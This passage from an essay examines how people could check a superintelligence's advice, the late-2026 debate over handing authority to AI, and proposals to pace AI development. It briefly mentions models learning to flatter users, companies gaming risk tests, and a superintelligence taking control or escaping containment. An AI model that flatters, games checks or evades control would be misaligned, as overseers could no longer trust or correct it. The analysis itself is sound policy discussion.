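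Their answer shows that waiting has a drawback, but knowing that the chance to act will pass isn't enough to decide what to do. A bad rule about space could last 60 years as easily as a good one. The case for acting early is strongest where people can already say what they want to prevent, such as one small group taking permanent control.

### When checking is easier than finding

Even if people can safely wait for a superintelligence's advice, they will have to decide whether to follow it. They won't be able to repeat its reasoning, but for some questions they won't need to.

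Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let it recover them from their product within a lifetime. You don't have to trust whoever found the primes, because you can check the answer by multiplying them.

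A claim that something does not exist is much harder to check. You can see at a glance that a move gives checkmate, but to confirm that a move that doesn't end the game is the best one, you would have to check that none of the others is better. Likewise, an adviser can easily show you a plan, but can't easily show you that no better plan exists.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check one claim of this kind by asking questions. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are the same if you can turn one into the other by renaming its points. If they are the same, a stronger mind can give you the renaming and you can check it line by line. If they differ, no renaming works, and with 50 points there are about 3×10⁶⁴ renamings to rule out. You can still test the claim that graphs A and B differ:

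1. Toss a coin in secret, and pick A for heads or B for tails.
2. Rename the points of that graph at random, and show the result to the stronger mind.
3. Ask which graph you started from.

If A and B really differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, so a capable enough mind will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, and even a superintelligence can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability ½, and 20 rounds with probability

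(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. All you have to do is toss coins, shuffle names and keep the tosses secret.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on several other people's work, proved that such conversations can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long the computer would take. For example, they could establish who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly, although the stronger mind might have to do an enormous amount of work.

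### Which questions about the future have a check?

The graph test works because the question is exact and you can make up test cases whose answers you know. Some of a planner's questions are nearly as easy to test. If an adviser says a tax law has a loophole, it can describe the transaction and a lawyer can check it against the law. If it says a rocket will reach orbit, engineers can launch one without a crew. You can check a forecast about next month by waiting a month.

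But suppose the question is whether a new constitution will still protect people after a thousand years of superintelligence. You could test the adviser on old constitutions, but it may have read how they turned out. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a partial remedy: training an AI on records in chronological order and having it forecast as it goes, so that it would predict 2016 knowing only what people had written up to 2015. That could produce a long record of fair tests, but they would all be about societies run by people. Unlike the graph test, they would not settle the question you asked.

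A superintelligence may therefore be more useful for finding flaws in safety plans than for guaranteeing that they will work. It can point to the step where it thinks a plan will fail, but if it thinks the plan is safe, people may have no evidence except its assurance.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge and criticise each other's answers. In one of their examples, the debaters disagree about where someone should go on holiday. One rules out Bali because the person's passport will not arrive in time, and the other answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can then check that one fact about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. This works well when a disagreement depends on a fact that the judge can check, but two debaters who disagree about whether people should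 merge with machines may never reach such a fact.

### Proofs about software, opinions about research

AI already does work that people cannot follow but can check. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many programs share. Programmers had tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if they crash. Fuzzing can't cover every input, because even a 100-byte file has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

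According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned existing fuzz tests into exact mathematical statements. It then proved that input at 239 entry points could not crash the software under certain conditions, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

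At a pace that would finish the formal Yang–Mills proof in 347 days, a person would need about 171 years to read the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks them, but people must again decide whether the statements being proved are the right ones. The statements here covered only single-threaded programs for one family of chips, running in a simplified model of Linux. A program can also pass and still do something harmful without crashing.

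Nobody has anything like Rocq for judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the researchers had to use experts' opinions as the answer key. At first the experts agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the experts had discussed the proposals in pairs and the researchers had kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The researchers then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that a human expert would match the key on 77% of these.

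The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than chance. Almost all the models scored so close to 50% that guessing could explain their results.

Some of the gap between models and experts may come from the test. When *TASTE* appeared on LessWrong, one reader calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The reader also complained that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the experts.

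A deeper problem is that the answer key consists of expert opinions, so the test could never show that a model was better than the experts. If the experts were right about 80% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score only 80%, because every correct disagreement with them would count as a mistake. This probably doesn't explain why today's models score near chance, since a good judge would at least agree with the experts on the easy cases. But it would make a superintelligence's score very hard to interpret.

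Models do much better when they get feedback from experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems from AI development and had at least two human experts attempt each one. The models chose experiments, a separate program ran them, and the models used the results to choose the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' scores with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate of its computing advantage is rough, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Still, AI systems can apparently be excellent experimenters in a field where they are poor judges of untested ideas.

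### What this means for advice on values and strategy

Strategic advice usually combines claims that differ in how easily they can be checked. An adviser that recommends a treaty on computer chips may claim that inspectors can detect a hidden data centre, that rivals will sign, and that the world will be better for it. Engineers can test the first claim by hiding a data centre and sending inspectors to look. Diplomats can check the second by asking the rivals, although a country that signs may later cheat. The third is about consequences that nobody can observe before deciding.

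MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an AI with a long record of good forecasts and correct answers might earn trust on questions that are harder to check. People do extend trust in this way, but *TASTE* found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks, judged proposals at close to chance. An AI's record in mathematics is good evidence that it will get the next theorem right, but much weaker evidence that it is right about what people should value.

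Training makes AI advice on values even riskier. Developers can train a model to write correct proofs because a checker rejects the wrong ones. If the only measure of good moral advice is whether people like it, a model will learn to give advice that people like. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advisers could flatter their users or encourage them to question their own views, and that the standards developers set now may carry over to superintelligent advisers. They therefore think work on these standards should not wait.

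Leaders might also reject good advice. Politicians already choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and may listen to a superintelligence only when they like what they hear. A minister who stubbornly rejects an answer that can be checked will eventually look foolish, but on questions of value, nobody else can easily tell stubbornness from sensible caution.

### The argument over a handover

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. People who hold this view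 compare it to self-driving cars, saying people should drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values.

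Anthropic's rivals had already argued for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for thousands of years by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions, and that even if that were true, nobody should give up self-determination for it. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as writing that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished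 governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all say that machines should not govern people. Amodei's objection to handing over authority would hold even if a superintelligence planned perfectly, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can check the machine's advice. A government could accept the objection and still ask for that advice. His remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction well enough, but the economy in his essay fits it less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

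Delegating many separate tasks may also amount to handing over government, which is the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, applies this worry to companies in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views. He argues that if human managers only slow a firm down, its owners have good reason to remove them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand what is happening in finance, politics or science. A minister who signs whatever the machine recommends, because nobody in the ministry can judge it, has authority in name only.

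OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as people become more capable and safety methods improve. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first one only if they could still monitor their models. The gap in intelligence matters less for questions whose answers people can check, as the graph test shows, and most for questions about values and long-term strategy, which perplexity does not test directly.

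*Being Against Handoverism*, a blog post, argues that the companies have rejected a handover without finding a better plan, and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and keeping trustworthy systems ahead of the others. His plan also requires a cap on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

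## What can people plan for when they do not know where they should end up?

People who stay in control of the future still have to decide what to do with it. They could describe a good society and work towards it, but ideas of a good society change over time, and life after the singularity may change the people who have to judge that society.

### Utopias that aged badly

In Plato's *Republic*, officials censor the poets, rig a lottery that decides which guardians may have children together, and take the babies from their mothers. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), citizens who twice travel without permission become slaves. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) concludes from such examples that any utopia people design today would look abhorrent to their more enlightened descendants.

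These utopias look better if we judge each proposal separately. More's citizens also work only six hours a day and mostly tolerate one another's religions, and Plato wanted to let women rule. These ideas have aged well, so the books are better evidence against adopting a complete design than against having any view of what would be good. Later readers' disgust doesn't show that a utopia was wrong unless those readers have better judgment than More or Plato did. If values change without improving, More might have found our society as repellent as we find parts of his Utopia. Planners can't assume that their descendants will be wiser, especially if machines can change what people want.

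### Choosing to become somebody else

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a deeper difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Imagine that you can become a vampire but can never change back. Your friends who have done it all say it is wonderful. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you compare how good each life would be for you.
2. You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one.
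3. Becoming one would also change what you value.
4. So you cannot make the comparison beforehand. Your friends can only tell you how the life suits somebody who already has a vampire's values.

Paul says much the same about having a first child. Merging with a machine might change a person at least as much.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies that you can treat your future values as one more uncertain thing and give them some weight. Suppose that you now rate life as a vampire at 2 and life as a human at 6, but as a vampire you would rate your life at 10. If your future rating has weight w, becoming a vampire is worth

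2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w

which is more than 6 if w is above one half. The difficulty is choosing w. With all the weight on future ratings, a machine that made people content with anything would always be worth switching on.

People already know enough about hunger, torture and losing a child to plan against them. Paul grants that you don't need to have been eaten by a shark to know that you don't want to be. People can also try to keep drastic changes voluntary and reversible. If the vampire's bite wore off after a week, you could try it and then decide, although the week might have changed your tastes a little.

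### Three things to aim at

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended giving up the ideal society as a goal and fighting the most urgent evils one at a time. He called this piecemeal engineering. He thought that people agree more easily about what is terrible than about what is perfect, and that the mistakes in a small reform are small enough to notice and undo. The writer Kevin Kelly later coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better every year without heading for any final state.

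MacAskill thinks this isn't enough for the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to rank them. He compares this approach to always stepping uphill, which gets you to the top of the nearest hill even if it is a low one. Brobin (2026) explains in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that MacAskill also believes the best possible future is a very narrow target. If so, people who only fix problems as they come up will probably miss it.

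He proposes aiming for a viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be like. Lost hikers who don't know where they should end up can still climb to higher ground and look around. The political philosopher John Rawls had listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests some equivalents for a whole society:

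- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds that a society would steer better if it kept many futures open, encouraged people to reflect on their values, and arranged its debates so that better arguments win over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

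One reader, Simon, asked when protopia and viatopia would recommend different actions. Suppose an AI system could cure several diseases next year, but nobody could switch it off once hospitals depended on it. Someone who only wanted to solve the most urgent problem might install it, while a viatopian would insist on an off switch first. Popper would probably have insisted too, since his method depends on being able to undo mistakes. He and MacAskill differ most over reversible reforms that lead nowhere in particular.

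### Whose higher ground?

David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. The example of the hikers suggests an answer, which is that it is often easier to see what would help with many goals than to choose the right one. Instrumental convergence relies on the same fact.

The list is a better guide than MacAskill's precise definition, which is harder to defend. The definition counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome is worth 1, a society with a 51% chance of the best outcome and a 49% chance of extinction is worth 0.51 and qualifies, although the list demands a very low risk of catastrophe. Applying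 the definition also means comparing a society with the best future, which people don't know how to describe.

Mathers also noticed that MacAskill says nothing about concentrated power or wealth. A dictatorship could have all five goods on the list. Simon thought that competitive markets with the right taxes might be a viatopia. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with MacAskill, replied that the first theorem of welfare economics only guarantees that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. That could be true of a world where one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable.

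The list may also be biased toward today's values. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Money and free choice help someone with a private project more than someone who thinks people can live well only in a close religious community. Similarly, a society that believes God has already revealed the truth might see constant reflection on values as a danger. Very low risk of catastrophe is the least biased item, since nearly every way of life requires people to survive.

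Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that better arguments would win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better and many use moral opinions to gain status. He thinks that getting better arguments to win may take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everybody accepts it.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from disaster and then debates what the most flourishing society would be before committing to one. MacAskill now treats this as one possible viatopia. He adds that it need not last long, because superintelligent help could speed up the thinking, though people would still have to decide how far to trust it.

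Keeping options open is itself a choice, and it leaves some people worse off. A group that wants to leave for another star would have to wait for everyone else to finish thinking. People who suffer under existing arrangements may also have to wait. If the world had stopped in 1800 to debate what a good society is, enslaved people would have suffered for as long as the debate delayed their freedom.

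Someone would also have to enforce the waiting. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary choices add up over decades to irreversible changes, so preventing such changes would take a very powerful world government. MacAskill's list has the same tension, because it includes both keeping many futures open and making the viatopian institutions hard to overturn. If those institutions turn out to be a mistake, people could be locked into them.

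A narrower version avoids part of this problem. A society could continue medicine, trade and most reforms as usual. It would require wide agreement only for a few steps that would bind everyone, such as launching probes to other stars, though it would still need the power to stop anyone who disagreed.

### Good enough in every future

A planner with a direction in mind still has to choose between actions without knowing which future will arrive. One method is robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, apply it to water supplies and other long-lived projects by using computers to test plans against thousands of possible futures.

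The following table does it by hand. The scores are invented, and 4 out of 10 is the lowest acceptable result.

| Plan | Making AI safe is easy | Making AI safe is hard | A hostile rival races whatever others do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Build under a speed limit | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Ban superintelligence | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4.0 |

Building fast has the best average outcome, but it is a disaster if safety is hard. Only the speed limit is acceptable in all three futures, so a robust satisficer chooses it.

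The average treats the three futures as equally likely. If safety is hard with probability h, and the other two futures share the rest equally, building fast scores 8.5 − 7.5h on average and the speed limit scores 6 − h. Building fast has the higher average if h is below about 38%. Two people can agree on every score and still prefer different plans if one thinks h is 20% and the other thinks it is 60%. A robust satisficer doesn't need to decide which of them is right about h.

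However, the result depends on the threshold. All three plans pass if the minimum is 1, and none passes if it is 6. Someone also has to estimate the scores, and a plan that passed could still fail in a future that nobody listed, which is the problem of unawareness again.

### Directions instead of destinations

Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn tried to give advice that people with very different politics could use. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, don't say how much anyone should care about equality, for example. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change whatever view a person already holds. If X is the emphasis you now give to some aim and Y is the new situation, they look for a simple rule that turns X into

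f_Y(X)

A rule such as "add something to X" would push socialists and libertarians in the same direction from different starting points. The result is called a vector field, after the diagrams in which an arrow at every point shows which way to go.

A village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI will bear her share of any risk of extinction from it, so anyone who cares at all about fairness has a new reason to want her to share the benefits.

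Economic growth could also make generosity easier to support. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. Someone who thinks such a payment is too expensive today could support it then without changing their values.

In their animal welfare example, banning factory farms costs each family $500 a year, and this cost matters in proportion to the share of income it takes. That share is 1% for a family earning $50,000 and 0.01% for a family earning $5 million. If families became a hundred times richer, a government could care about animals a hundred times less than its predecessor and still pass the ban, but a government that didn't care about animals at all would never pass it. So before a singularity, it may be more important for those in power to give some weight to each important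 value than to get the weights exactly right.

Bostrom and colleagues also think most people would rather be certain of power over their own lives than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. That gives nearly everyone a reason to oppose extreme concentrations of power while nobody knows who would hold it.

The method is less useful when two of its recommended directions conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want AI to progress fast enough to benefit people alive today, but they also want developers to be careful. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people who care only about those now living. The method shows that speed and caution both matter more than usual, but someone still has to estimate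 how much a delay would reduce the risk.

### A speed limit for AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. If he is right, that delay easily passes the 0.75-point test for each year.

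On 30 November he followed this with an outline for American legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to assess the risks of powerful new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. No one could use a much stronger model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

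The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop that I. J. Good described. If each generation of AI took half as long to build as the one before, starting at 120 days, ten generations would take less than 240 days. If developers had to wait 75 days before using each model to help build the next, the ten waits alone would take 750 days. Developers could shorten this by continuing to work with older models during the waits.

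Amodei assumes a good deal about life after superintelligence in his plan. He expects abundance and great advances in medicine, and thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also assumes that governments will still be able to block a model when it matters most.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how he would find out he was wrong. Mowshowitz also doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain companies, since a company that wanted to could game them.

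Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay is far too short. He estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

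In the invented table, Lifland would lower the speed limit's score from 5 to perhaps 2 in the future where safety is hard. None of the three plans would then be acceptable in every future, so a robust satisficer would have to look for a fourth, such as Lifland's treaty. The treaty does badly if China refuses to sign. In that case, Lifland would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

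Anthropic has begun with a smaller step. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the new offer amounts to slowing to 85. If there are six more generations of Claude to come, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

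Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Even a permanent ban would keep options open, because a later Congress could repeal it, whereas nobody may be able to undo a superintelligence that has taken control. But unless other countries adopt the ban too, a hostile rival could still build superintelligence.

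David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, objects from the other side. VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and makers of small custom models cannot. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) recounts that in September he had told Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for permission, since their companies lead the field.

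Even people who want a slowdown should answer Sacks's point about costs. Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning implies that almost everyone has reason to worry about a few companies gaining control of superintelligence. Lawmakers could partly answer the objection by applying the rules only above a high level of capability. Sacks's advice that a company slow down on its own is less convincing, because that company might lose its place to a less careful one.

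### Asking for brakes

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed at one count in July, asks for much less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

It also assumes little about life after superintelligence, saying only that AI could help create a dramatically better future but might not. It does assume that there will be time to use the brakes and that society would spend the time gained on making AI safer. This closely fits one of Bostrom and colleagues' aims, which is for the world to be able to take drastic steps in time if failing to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe, whether or not it ever needs to.

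The request is modest enough that people who disagree about the future could sign it together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than react to a crisis in a panic.

Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence, finds the letter too soft. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as saying that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the letter could contain self-improving machines.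 Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the vague wording, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

Other critics see any preparation for a global slowdown as a step towards international tyranny. Stopping AI research would require ways to find hidden computers and punish the people who use them, and a government could turn these against its opponents. The letter does not say who would control a slowdown or who could force them to give up that control.
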